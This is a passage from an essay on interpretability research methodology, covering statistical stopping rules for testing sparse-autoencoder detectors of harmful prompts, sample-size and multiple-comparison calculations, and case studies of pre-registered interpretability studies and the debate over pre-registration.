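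Fixed margins are more common, and they can behave strangely. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, looked for latents that track biological concepts, such as which gene segment part of an antibody came from. They scored each latent by F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that really have the concept) and recall (the share of items with the concept that the latent flags). A trivial classifier that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the concept's prevalence π. Its F1 is therefore 2π ÷ (1 + π). A latent counted as a feature only if

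F1 > 2π ÷ (1 + π) + 0.2

If a concept is found in 5% of sequences, the trivial classifier scores 0.10 and the pass mark is 0.30. If it is found in half of them, the trivial classifier scores 0.67 and the pass mark is 0.87. The 0.2 margin is 22% of the distance to a perfect score in the first case and 60% in the second. If more than two-thirds of the sequences have the concept, the pass mark is above 1 and even a perfect latent fails. Setting the margin at a quarter of the distance to a perfect score would avoid this problem.

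Haque and colleagues call their threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say that latents just below it probably still track the concept to some extent. A somewhat arbitrary cutoff matters little when it only decides which latents go on a list, but a team that would end a project over the result needs a better reason for where it sets the threshold.

### How many prompts the test needs

The team runs both detectors on the same prompts. Only the prompts on which they disagree help show which detector is better. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, the dictionary alone is right on 40 and the probe alone is right on 20. They disagree on 6% of the prompts, and the dictionary is two percentage points more accurate.

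If d is the share of prompts on which they disagree and n is the number of prompts, then

standard error of the gain ≈ √(d ÷ n)

This gives √(0.06 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.77 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 1.5 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5 points. The formula also works in reverse, to find the number of prompts needed for a given gain:

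n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d ÷ gain²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning that the test detects a true gain of this size four times out of five. Detecting a two-point gain takes about 1,200 prompts with 6% disagreement and about 3,900 with 20%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, by Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), also shows that the sample needed to compare two language systems depends on how often they agree. The team can estimate the disagreement rate, d, on its validation data before using the test set.

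A smaller gain can be better evidence than a larger one if the systems being compared disagree less often. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, considers a gain of 3.0 points in one comparison more informative than a gain of 3.5 in another with the same number of questions, because the first pair of systems disagreed much less often.

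Testing the two detectors on separate sets of prompts would take about 2,900 prompts for each. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the formulas for separate and paired sets on 40 pairings of language models from a public leaderboard. The formula for separate sets typically required about twice as many questions as the paired one. Standard calculators can also lead to too small a sample. Some return a figure for separate samples, and a user who adjusts it for shared questions by multiplying by one minus the correlation gets about half the right number. In Kotawala's worked example, this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

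On a very small test set, the team can count the items on which two methods disagree. If the methods are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Five disagreements would all favour the same method 6.25% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time, so a result at the 5% level takes at least six disagreements that all favour one method. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents, notes that six of its 60 tasks is already ten percentage points. A comparison that small can't confirm a two-point gain.

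Often the team can't enlarge an existing test set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises calculating the smallest gain the test could reliably detect before deciding whether to run it. With 300 prompts and 6% disagreement, that gain is about four points, which is two-thirds of the gap between the team's baseline and its ceiling.

A relative margin can also become too small to measure. If the probe scored 95.5%, a third of the remaining gap would be half a percentage point, and the test would need about 19,000 prompts. Finding harder prompts would probably take less work than labelling that many.

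The formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but many test sets contain families of similar prompts, such as twenty requests that all use the same jailbreak. A method that handles one of them probably handles the others. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of prompts in a family and r is how strongly the difference between the two methods correlates within families. With families of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the team needs 2.9 times as many prompts, or about 3,500 instead of 1,200. Kotawala gives a much more extreme case from an exam benchmark with 14 subjects. Two neighbouring models seemed to need 432 questions to tell apart, but one was ahead mainly in particular subjects, and the corrected number was 13,621.

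Teams that use AUROC can't count disagreements this way, but they can resample the prompts with replacement, recompute both scores, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences between the two scores is the interval. Neither approach accounts for variation between training runs. A dictionary trained from another random start might score a point lower, so a team that wants to judge the method rather than one trained dictionary has to train several.

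### Pass, fail and undecided

The team has two numbers to compare with its interval, zero and the margin of two points. If the whole interval is below two points, the dictionary fails, because any gain is too small to pay for it. If the interval is above zero and reaches two points or more, it passes. If the interval includes both zero and two points, the test hasn't decided anything. With 1,200 prompts, the interval is about 1.4 points each way:

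| Measured gain | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 points | 1.0 to 3.8 | Pass |
| 1.1 points | −0.3 to 2.5 | Undecided |
| 0.4 points | −1.0 to 1.8 | Fail |

A dictionary that really gains two points passes this test about 80% of the time, fails about 2.5% of the time, and is otherwise undecided. A dictionary that gains nothing passes about 2.5% of the time and fails about 80% of the time. With a very large test set, the interval could run from 0.3 to 1.5 points, and the dictionary would fail even though it is almost certainly better than the probe.

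A pass shows that the dictionary is better than the probe and may be two points better. A stricter team could require the whole interval to be above two points. But with 1,200 prompts, a dictionary would then need a true gain of about four points to pass reliably, and the ceiling limits the gain to six.

People often use a simpler rule and drop a method if it is "not significantly better" than the baseline. With 300 prompts, a dictionary with a true gain of two points, which is worth having, would reach significance only about 29% of the time, so this rule would usually drop it. With 10,000 prompts, a non-significant result would be strong evidence that any gain is tiny. A non-significant result is a reason to stop only if the test was large enough to detect the gain the team cares about.

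Kotawala makes the same distinction for leaderboards. In 11 of the 40 model pairings, including all seven with a gap of two points or less, there weren't enough questions to resolve the gap. According to Kotawala, this means only that the benchmark is too small for a gap of that size, not that the models are equal.

The team needs a plan for inconclusive results, because people who like a method will tend to read them as encouraging. In *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfairness, the software reports "insufficient sample" and an interval when a category has fewer than 25 pairs of prompts, and the person writing up the results can't turn that into a verdict. A project that costs money every month also needs a stopping point. The team could add 1,200 more prompts once, which would narrow the interval enough that it would almost always exclude either zero or two points.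 If it excluded neither, the team would stop.

### Looking more than once

Adding prompts after an undecided result gives luck a second chance, just as interim analyses do in clinical trials. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them the investigators analysed results while the trial was running, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Pocock then calculated what happens when two treatments are equally good and investigators test for a difference at the 5% level each time they look:

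| Number of looks | Chance of finding a false difference | Level to use at each look to keep the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |

Pocock counted false differences in either direction, whereas a gate is meant to stop useless methods from passing. Repeated looks increase that error nearly as much. A test that passes 5% of useless methods at a single look passes about 13% of them over five looks.

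The correction is easy to apply, but the investigators have to fix the number of looks beforehand. Pocock illustrated it with a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if the investigators had planned five looks. By the last look, 53% of patients on one combination had responded and 34% on the other. This difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it missed the stricter 1.6% level, so Pocock considered the result interesting but inconclusive. Early results are also unstable, as *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* points out, so an impressive first look is weaker evidence than it seems.

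If an early look at the results can only end the project, it doesn't raise the false-pass rate, because a useless method gets no extra chance to pass. But it will sometimes end a good project.

Trying several versions of a method raises the chance of a lucky pass, just as looking several times does. Suppose the team tests ten useless dictionaries, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Under the team's own rule, which passes about 2.5% of useless dictionaries, it is still 22%. The true figure is somewhat lower because results on the same prompts against the same probe aren't independent, but a team that reports only its best dictionary hides the problem. The versions can also be different settings of one method. Haque and colleagues accepted a latent if it passed at any of five activation thresholds,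 which gave each latent up to five chances.

The team could test each of the ten dictionaries at a tenth of the usual level, 0.5% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but the test then needs about 2,000 prompts instead of 1,200 for the same power. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala estimates that the sample must be about 2.1 times as large. Kotawala found almost the same increase for a method that lets people check the results and stop at any time.

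Choosing the best of the ten on validation data and testing only that one usually takes less test data. This works only if the team has learned nothing from the test set, and the surest way to ensure that is to have someone outside the project keep the prompts and labels. The team hands over its finished detector and baseline, and the keeper runs both and reports whether the detector passed. The keeper also records every run, so that nobody can repeat the test without disclosing it. Once the team has changed its method in response to a score, that test set has become validation data, and the next test needs new prompts. If the plan allows one extension, the keeper should hold two batches of prompts from the start.

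Pocock recommended keeping interim trial results similarly secret because investigators who see them may behave differently, especially when a difference looks promising but isn't significant.

### What a gate saves

Suppose a project takes six months and has a 20% chance of producing a method that works. Without a gate, the team spends six months on every idea and one in five succeeds, so each success takes 30 months of work on average.

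If the team first runs a half-month test on each of 100 ideas, and the test passes 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, then 16 of the 20 good ideas and 8 of the 80 bad ones pass. The team spends 50 months on tests and 144 months on the 24 projects that pass, and gets 16 successes, which is about 12 months per success.

The gate in the third column of the table takes just as long and rejects bad ideas just as well, but passes only 10% of the good ones.

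| For 100 ideas | No gate | Useful gate | Badly chosen gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months on tests | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Months on full projects | 600 | 144 | 60 |
| Successes | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Months per success | 30 | 12 | 55 |

The badly chosen gate nearly doubles the months per success, even though the team works far fewer months in total. If t is the share of good ideas that pass and the other numbers stay the same, the months per success are 6 + 4.9 ÷ t, which is below 30 only if t is more than about 20%.

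These numbers are invented, and two of the assumptions behind them favour gates. One is that the team has plenty of ideas. A team with only a few might prefer to spend more time on each, since even the useful gate stops a fifth of the projects that would have succeeded. The other is that full projects take a long time. If a project took one month instead of six, the useful gate would only reduce the time spent per success from 5 months to about 4.6.

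Drug companies have used gates like these for a long time, on a much larger scale. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled drug development as a series of tests. Each one multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by

share of good candidates that pass ÷ share of bad candidates that pass

The useful gate multiplies the odds by 8, from 1 in favour and 4 against to 2 in favour and 1 against. The badly chosen gate leaves the odds unchanged, so the ideas that pass are no better on average than the ideas that went in.

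Their model also suggests that the choice of test matters more than the number of candidates tested. When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation between a test and the final outcome by 0.1 can be worth as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. The model simulates a field with a huge number of possible molecules. Interpretability teams have far fewer ideas, and perhaps better odds on each, so the effect is probably smaller for them. Still, it suggests that a team should use a spare week to find a more relevant task rather than to train ten more dictionaries.

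Scannell and Bosley describe how an early test in drug development may predict the next test well but the final outcome badly. The early decisions then look successful because the candidates that pass keep doing well, even though the company is no closer to a working drug. An interpretability team could make the same mistake if it chose dictionaries by explained variance, then checked them with another measure that rewards good reconstruction.

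Haque and colleagues found a related mismatch. Their TopK latents could pass the F1 mark, but amplifying latents that tracked a gene segment didn't reliably make the model produce more antibodies with that segment. Another SAE design steered the model well, though its latents were harder to interpret. A pass mark based on interpretability could have rejected the design that was better for steering.

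A team can also pre-register a carefully chosen measure and still learn little. *HiPACE* (2026) studied feature absorption, a fault in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over the case. It pre-registered a test on families of 4 to 10 related nouns and predicted a negative correlation, but the result was positive. The measure had a chance level of 1 ÷ K for a family of K words, so small families scored higher whatever the SAE had learned. After the researchers subtracted the chance level, the correlations fell to almost zero. They concluded that the prediction had failed on the registered measure and remained open on a corrected one. If the team had made passing that test a condition for continuing, it would have ended the project because of a fault in the measure.

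A badly chosen task can therefore make a gate worse than no gate, however early the team writes down the rule. The team can check a gate by running it on a few methods whose value is already known. If the gate rejects a method that people find useful for the same purpose, the team should change the task before relying on the result.

### Evidence that gates save effort

Nobody seems to have compared similar research teams with and without stopping rules, in interpretability or in a neighbouring field, so we can only guess how much, if anything, the rules save. The closest evidence comes from records of projects that had them.

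Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, tested ideas from physics for making language models smaller, using an AI agent to run the computations. Of 18 concluded studies, 17 had negative results. For the five that the paper describes in full, the recorded time ranges from zero, for an idea that other researchers had already published in a different form, to 3.4 hours. The gates therefore took very little time. But nobody pursued the same ideas without gates, and some might have been abandoned within a day anyway.

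A larger but less direct example comes from research funding. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used internal data from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for funding risky energy research, whose staff can shorten, extend or end projects. Staff changed projects often and reacted more to poor performance than to good. Projects they shortened or cut produced fewer short-term results than other projects that ended up the same size. Staff may have been good at spotting weak projects, but the cuts may also have disrupted good work, and nobody can observe what those projects would have produced otherwise.

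Google DeepMind's regret about the first six months of its 2024 work on reconstruction also suggests that an earlier test might have saved time. But this is a judgement in hindsight, and teams seldom write about projects that such a test would have wrongly ended.

### A one-page stopping rule

A team can copy the left column and replace the answers on the right, which belong to the imaginary team.

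| Entry | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Date and place | 3 March, in a public repository, before anyone has run a detector on the test prompts |
| Claim | A sparse probe on the new dictionary detects harmful prompts more accurately than a linear probe on raw activations |
| Reason for the task | The detector will screen prompts like these every day |
| Baselines | A linear probe, with the same labelled examples and the same number of settings as the sparse probe. A dictionary with random weights serves as a control |
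| Ceiling | 97%, from a careful second check of 500 labels. If the linear probe comes within three points of it, the team finds harder prompts before testing |
| Margin | Two points of accuracy, a third of the gap, because the dictionary costs about 17 hours of work a month |
| Test prompts | Two batches of 1,200 from a source that the team did not train on. A colleague outside the project keeps both |
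| Versions | Up to ten dictionaries. The team picks one on validation data and submits only that one |
| Looks | One, or two if the first is undecided, with a 97% interval each time to allow for the second |
| Pass | The interval is above zero and reaches two points or more, and the dictionary also beats the random control. The team starts the six-month project |
| Fail | The whole interval is below two points, or the dictionary does not beat the random control. The team stops work on dictionaries for this task and publishes the scores |
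| Undecided | The team uses the second batch and combines it with the first. If the result is still undecided, it stops |
| What a failure counts against | This dictionary design as a detector of harmful prompts. It does not count against using the dictionary to look for unknown concepts |
| Who can override the rule | The head of the group, who must publish the reason within a week |
| Changes to the plan | The team dates every change and also reports the result under the original rule |

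## Studies that fixed their criteria in advance

Few interpretability researchers have published anything like the imaginary team's one-page rule, but some have written down predictions, thresholds or tests before seeing their results, which Google DeepMind's team had not done publicly before it moved away from SAEs. In one of these studies, a failed criterion ruled out the method being tested. In three others, the researcher claimed less as a result, and in another, the main conclusion stayed the same. None of the failures ended a project.

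### Predictions about a maze

In 2023, a small team studied a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner, and the researchers wanted to know what the network would do when the cheese was elsewhere. Throughout the project, each of them wrote down predictions so they could later tell what had really surprised them. They also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

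Before releasing anything, the team posted a questionnaire so that readers could commit to predictions too. They asked, for example, how likely it was that a linear probe halfway through the network could recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy. Other questions used a series of thresholds, such as whether the team could cut the rate of reaching the cheese by 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% without much harming the network's ability to reach the corner.

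The questionnaire asked readers for numerical predictions, but it set no pass mark and did not specify what the team would do differently if a guess was wrong. Readers also answered after the team had finished its first round of experiments, so their answers tested their own intuitions rather than the team's plan.

### A method that lost to its baseline

One way to find the mechanisms inside a network is to split its weights into many small parts and group the parts that work together, using a score for how closely two parts belong together. The existing score, coactivation, is high when two parts matter on the same inputs. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner (Goodfire) tested a pre-registered candidate, Fisher cosine, which compares how two parts affect the network's output.

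The test used networks whose true groups were known. It measured success with the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of parts that the true grouping and the method's grouping both put together, and corrects for luck:

adjusted Rand index = (shared pairs − expected by chance) ÷ (most possible − expected by chance)

Suppose the true groups are {A, B} and {C, D}. A random grouping into two pairs would share two-thirds of a pair with them on average. A method that returns the true groups shares both pairs, so its index is (2 − 0.67) ÷ (2 − 0.67) = 1. A method that returns {A, C} and {B, D} shares none, so its index is (0 − 0.67) ÷ (2 − 0.67) = −0.5. Random groupings have an average index of 0.

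Mayner predicted that Fisher would beat coactivation. Before running the main comparison, he also set a threshold for coactivation, which had to tell pairs from the same mechanism apart from other pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.60. If it passed and matched the true groups while Fisher did not, his hypothesis would be refuted.

| | 20 published networks | 27 artificial test cases |
|---|---|---|
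| Coactivation's AUROC on pairs | 0.997 | 0.474 |
| Did coactivation pass the gate? | Yes | No |
| Coactivation's adjusted Rand index | 0.992 | −0.001 |
| Fisher's adjusted Rand index | −0.012 | 0.361 |

(The first column uses a continuous version of coactivation, and the second an on-off version.)

On the published networks, Fisher did no better than randomly shuffled scores, and coactivation was almost perfect. Fisher was well ahead on the artificial cases, but coactivation had failed its gate there. Mayner therefore did not count the result as a win over a working baseline, only as a sign that Fisher picks up something in cases built that way. Most gates guard against a weak new method, but this one kept a weak baseline from misleading readers, which is the more common problem in the SAE literature.

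The last stage used a language model with 67 million parameters. Mayner had planned to split its text so that no document fell on both sides, but the text came already shuffled, with no record of which document each sequence came from. He therefore reached no verdict on the planned question. Before computing any test score, he wrote and committed a separate protocol for a different question. Its weaker split ensured only that no identical sequences fell on both sides, so different passages from one document could still end up on both.

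Mayner then tested whether either of two other scores, tangent-field and K-FAC, could replace coactivation. He measured how much the model's predictions worsened when it kept only some of the groups. He chose the number of groups on 195 validation sequences and then opened 196 sealed ones. Both scores did clearly worse than coactivation, and he recommended keeping it. Another planned comparison required 256 matched pairs in each condition, but he found none, so he reported no number for it.

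Fisher was used in this last stage only as a control. The failed prediction had ruled it out as a replacement for coactivation, though the search had continued with other candidates.

### Claims that shrank

In May 2026, a researcher tried to explain why small transformers sometimes internally represent the world behind their data, such as the board in a game. The researcher hypothesized that activations contain a feature exactly when the model needs it to predict the next token. The researcher trained small models on seven kinds of data and, for two of those kinds, committed numerical predictions to a public code repository before training.

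The first task was maze navigation. To predict the next step of a path, a model needs the current cell and the goal, but not the starting cell. The researcher predicted that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. The probe scored 0.15 higher (0.20 against 0.05), so the prediction failed.

The researcher then added a second mechanism, that transformers also copy forward whatever stood at a distinctive place in the input, useful or not. A second commit, four days after the first, covered web-server logs and contained one prediction for each half of the revised idea. The size of the first request in a session should be present in the activations because the model can simply copy it. A running count of large responses should be absent because the model would have to compute it for no benefit. The first prediction held, with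 a gap of 0.17. The second failed, with a gap of 0.29 that fell only to 0.22 after the researcher allowed for position in the session.

The researcher gave up the broad hypothesis and kept only the claim about copying, giving it about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious attempt to disprove it. Only the web logs tested this claim, because the researcher had invented it to explain the maze result, though the post counts both as tests it passed. An earlier result on music had seemed to support the original hypothesis, because the beat was absent from the activations, as the hypothesis implied. The researcher had not recorded a prediction for that analysis, and the two later attempts with recorded predictions both went against the hypothesis.

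*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a larger study, examined whether automated interpretability scores measure what they should. It used fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE latents. In fuzzing, a common scoring method, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit a latent's description. In 91% of the stored texts where the latent fired, the most strongly activating token was exactly in the middle, because the software had cropped the text around it. A rule that predicted a match whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, got a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

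The size of that lead is somewhat uncertain because the site does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the code. If the software had placed the marks on non-matching texts at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically significant.

A shortcut like this might only raise every score, or it might also change which latents look best, which would be worse. Before analyzing 49 latents with one commercial scoring model, Chen wrote a decision rule to test for a change in ranking. The verdict would be "harm" if the stored scores correlated more strongly with the position of the strongest token than with scores on clean texts, with an interval that excluded zero. The rank correlations were 0.51 with position and 0.73 with the clean scores, and the verdict was "geometry confound present, ranking harm not shown."

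So the paper claims that the scores can be too high, not that published rankings are wrong. Chen also tested the rule's sensitivity on invented rankings that mixed the two influences. The rule first returned "harm" when position made up 60% of the mix, so it could have missed a moderate distortion of the rankings, and the verdict is closer to "undecided" than to "no harm".

The third case concerns SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points. Researchers often match latents across two such SAEs by the similarity of their directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether removing a latent changes a vision model's output in the same way as removing its match. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error is

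error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² ÷ Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums running over the test images. A match whose removal has the same effect at half the size gets an error of exactly 0.25, and Li set the pass mark there. Before measuring the three main settings, he also fixed two controls, a cheap rule for predicting passes from the latents' directions, and three comparisons. They came out very differently:

- Matched pairs had to pass more often than pairs in the controls. They did in all three settings, where 12%, 41% and 70% passed, against at most one control pair in any setting.
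- The test had to agree with itself across two halves of the images more often than the cheap rule agreed with it, by a set margin. One setting out of three was enough, and one setting managed it, by a single pair out of 2,560. On fresh images, none did.
- Latents that passed had to keep the same meaning in the other SAE. More than nine in ten latents had no clear meaning in terms of the available image labels, so Li could not make the comparison.

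The second comparison met Li's criterion for success, but he did not claim success. He reported that the result depended on one pair and concluded that the data do not separate the test from the simple rule. Readers can still hold him to the first comparison.

The pass mark of 0.25 was also just a choice. In the setting where 12% of pairs passed, 7.5% would have passed at a mark of 0.1 and 16% at 0.5. Li published those shares, so readers can see how much the result depends on the mark.

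### A rejected prediction that changed little

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) made the most thorough advance commitment of these studies. Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Such evidence is of little use if two competent analysts with the same model and tool would give contradictory accounts.

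The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". He planned 18,480 ways of searching for the circuit, all built from settings that other researchers had already published. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim, for example that the behaviour sits mainly in the early layers and is spread over many components. His main measure was the flip rate, the chance that two different analyses lead to different claims:

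flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of analyses and n is the number that support each claim. If six of ten analyses support one claim and four support another, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12) ÷ 90, or about 0.53.

Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026 and tagged the plan in a public repository before the main run. He drafted two abstracts, one for each possible direction of the result, so that he could not present either result as a surprise. The paper is dated six days later.

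One of the seven search methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 analyses. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim, and the flip rate was 0.73, against a threshold of 0.20. Only 41% of the analyses supported the most common claim, while even the loosest standard set in advance required 80%. One of the two most common claims placed the behaviour in early layers, and the other placed it in late layers.

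Mahale's second failed prediction was that claims from real circuits would be about as unstable as claims from random circuits of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, claims from real circuits were more stable, with a flip rate of 0.27 against 0.42 for random ones. The overall flip rates, 0.73 for real circuits and 0.68 for random ones, were misleading because a large random circuit touches every component of the model and so always produces the same claim. The paper therefore does not claim that circuits are no better than random ones, but its main conclusion stayed the same.

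The headline flip rate was 0.73, so far above the 0.20 threshold that fixing the threshold in advance hardly mattered. It mattered more for a stricter version of the test, which left circuit size out of the claim and compared only circuits of the same size. The flip rate there was 0.27, and someone who had seen it first could have found reasons to set the threshold at 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the conclusion they wanted.

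Nobody knows yet whether the result holds for other models. Mahale committed a plan to test a second model, Pythia-160m, with criteria for what would count as a replication, but had not run the test when the paper came out.

### When the plan has to change

Almost none of these plans were followed without changes. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a paper about behavioural experiments on language models, Vaccaro (2026) accepts departures from a plan if the researcher discloses and justifies them. Readers most need to know whether the researcher decided on the change before or after seeing the result it affects. Mahale records this for every deviation in a file that, by his own rule, he can add to but not edit.

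Chen made several changes before seeing the scores they could affect. In a trial run of an open simulation model, 21 of 100 sequences failed because the software kept only the 20 most likely next tokens, and sometimes none of them was a digit. Chen raised the limit to 100 before the full run. An early set of clean texts had its strongest tokens bunched at the two ends, so Chen discarded it before using it for any scoring. Neither change could have favoured a particular answer. Chen also lists the analyses that had no advance plan, including some of the most striking ones, and Li marks every such analysis with a dagger.

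Other changes respond to something that doesn't work at all. Mahale could have repaired the search method that crashed, but he left it out and reported the failure because the software library was part of what he was testing.

Vaccaro suggests planning some changes in advance with if-then rules. For example, if a trial run shows accuracy below 20%, the researchers will lengthen the context by 500 tokens. Mayner could have done the same for the document split, with a fallback in case the text had no document labels. Because nobody can foresee every surprise, a new, separately dated plan for the new question is a reasonable second best. The researcher with the maze prediction likewise committed the revised hypothesis before testing it on new data.

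### The dispute over pre-registration

Vaccaro answers six objections. She writes about experiments that use language models in place of human participants or study them as decision-makers, but most of her arguments apply to interpretability too, since training a probe or rescoring a latent also requires few resources and leaves many choices open.

Vaccaro argues that low-cost experiments make selective reporting a bigger problem, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. She is replying to Horton and colleagues, whom she quotes as arguing that pre-registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, since anyone can rerun a suspicious result. She simulated 2,430 ways of testing whether an irrelevant number pulls a language model's estimates towards it. Depending on the version, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly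 negative.

Her reply is right about the person who runs the experiment. The objection still has some merit, because when experiments are easy to run, researchers can also run every reasonable version and publish the full range of results, as Mahale did. That doesn't replace a plan, since somebody still has to decide which versions are reasonable.

Researchers can game pre-registration by trying everything in private, then registering the version that works as the plan. This creates the same problem as looking at results repeatedly, except that nobody sees the earlier looks. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried first. She admits that people can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier.

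Some of the interpretability studies disclosed their trial runs. Chen compared two scoring models on 40 neurons, found no significant difference, and then wrote the plan for a run on 400. The new model did better by 0.037, or by 0.039 without the 40 trial neurons. Li designed his test and fitted the simple rule on a development setting, which he left out of all the comparisons.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stricter answer in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They point out that an ordinary plan protects against cheating only because the data do not exist yet, whereas researchers can always practise on a released language model. So they register the whole analysis and run it on the first suitable model to come out afterwards. To test this, they asked language models to identify AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, which they presumed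 were all written by people, and to say which of two days' meals had fewer calories, where there was no real difference on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models, and some combinations produced false findings. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, then ran it on six models released after that date. Across all 20 models, about 73% of the false findings on each task disappeared on the next model.

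Thomas and colleagues ran their main test on the first eligible model released after the registration. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, one did so again on the new one. Seven is a small number, and the protocol makes this kind of gaming harder but does not rule it out.

The objection interpretability researchers are most likely to feel is that pre-registration stifles discovery, because many good findings begin with something nobody was looking for. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore freely if they label the work as exploration, and that a surprising result becomes more believable when a registered follow-up confirms it.

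The best finding in Li's paper was unplanned, and his registered plan did not prevent it. After seeing his results, he thought of a better low-compute rule, which compares what two latents add to the model's activations as well as their directions. It made 23 to 34 mistakes per setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the registered rule. He then froze both rules and tested them on a second sample of latents, where the new rule made 32 to 38 mistakes and the registered one made 58 to 63.

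The reply leaves out the time and attention it takes to fix criteria in advance. A researcher who has to specify every prompt and threshold before starting may choose questions that are easy to specify. The cases here can't show whether that happens, because nobody sees the projects that researchers didn't start.

**Any single plan is arbitrary.** The interpretability record supports this objection best. One registered criterion in Chen's study was whether a small scoring model kept at least half its score when its explanations were blank. It kept only 12%, so the verdict was that a shortcut was "not shown". But the model had never seen blank explanations in training. When Chen trained the same model with no explanations from the start, it reached 83% of the full score, so it could evidently do very well without them. Mahale registered a test of whether the claims varied more than the circuits'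 actual behaviour. It passed easily on all circuits together but failed at six of ten circuit sizes.

Vaccaro suggests registering a range of versions and a rule for combining them, which helps with the choices a researcher has thought of. Mahale registered thousands of versions, but his plan did not cover the size of the circuit because it was an outcome, not a setting. He reported the registered result alongside a breakdown by size, and Chen likewise reported the verdict together with the better control. A team with a stopping rule can't always do that, because it has to either stop or go on. Its rule needs a provision like the imaginary team's, which lets a named person override the result and explain why.

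Published code lets others repeat the final analysis, but Vaccaro argues that this is not enough because the code does not show which other analyses the researcher tried and dropped, and busy reviewers are unlikely to look for them.

One objection is that pre-registration favours significance tests. She replies that a plan can just as well specify an estimate, a margin or a prediction, as several of the plans here did. Li's pass mark, for example, is a limit on the size of an error.

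According to Vaccaro, registered studies in psychology report smaller effects and more null results than others, as one would expect if registration reduces selective reporting. But the people who register may also differ from those who don't. Nobody seems to have compared registered and unregistered studies in interpretability.

### How far to trust the date

The value of an advance commitment depends on the evidence that it came before the results. The easiest way to provide that evidence is to put the plan in one's own code repository, as Mahale and the researcher with the maze prediction did. Most such repositories use Git, which stores a date with every saved version. However, Git takes that date from the researcher's own computer, and the researcher can set it to anything.

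Git also gives each commit a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the files, the date and the earlier history. Changing the plan later changes the hash, so an outsider who recorded the original hash can detect the change. If no outsider recorded it, the owner can rewrite the history and publish the new version as if it had always been there. The owner can also move the tag that marks a commit as the plan. Mahale checked that all 22 uploaded code files matched his repository, which is good evidence that he ran the code he published, but not of when he wrote the plan.

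Chen promises to release the plans, a lab notebook and fingerprints of every input file when the paper is published. Until then, readers have to rely on the paper's account of which rules came first. Fingerprints released then will show that the files belong together, but not which files are older.

A public registry such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted dates each plan itself, so a researcher can't backdate one without the registry's help, and it keeps a copy that the researcher can't quietly alter. A researcher can still register several contradictory plans and mention only the one that worked, especially where the registry lets plans stay private, or run the experiment first and register afterwards. Vaccaro's template has researchers confirm that they have not started collecting data, but she says this does not guarantee that they comply.

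For most purposes, a self-hosted commit is still useful. In interpretability research, honest misremembering of what one expected is a greater danger than forgery, and a dated file in one's own repository corrects for it almost as well as a registry does. The file's date is also easier to believe when the result went against the author. The researcher with the maze prediction had no reason to backdate predictions that failed. A verifiable date matters more when a prediction succeeds, as Mahale's main one did, or when a company or funder has a stake in the answer. In those cases the team can register the plan, or at least deposit the commit's hash with a registry.

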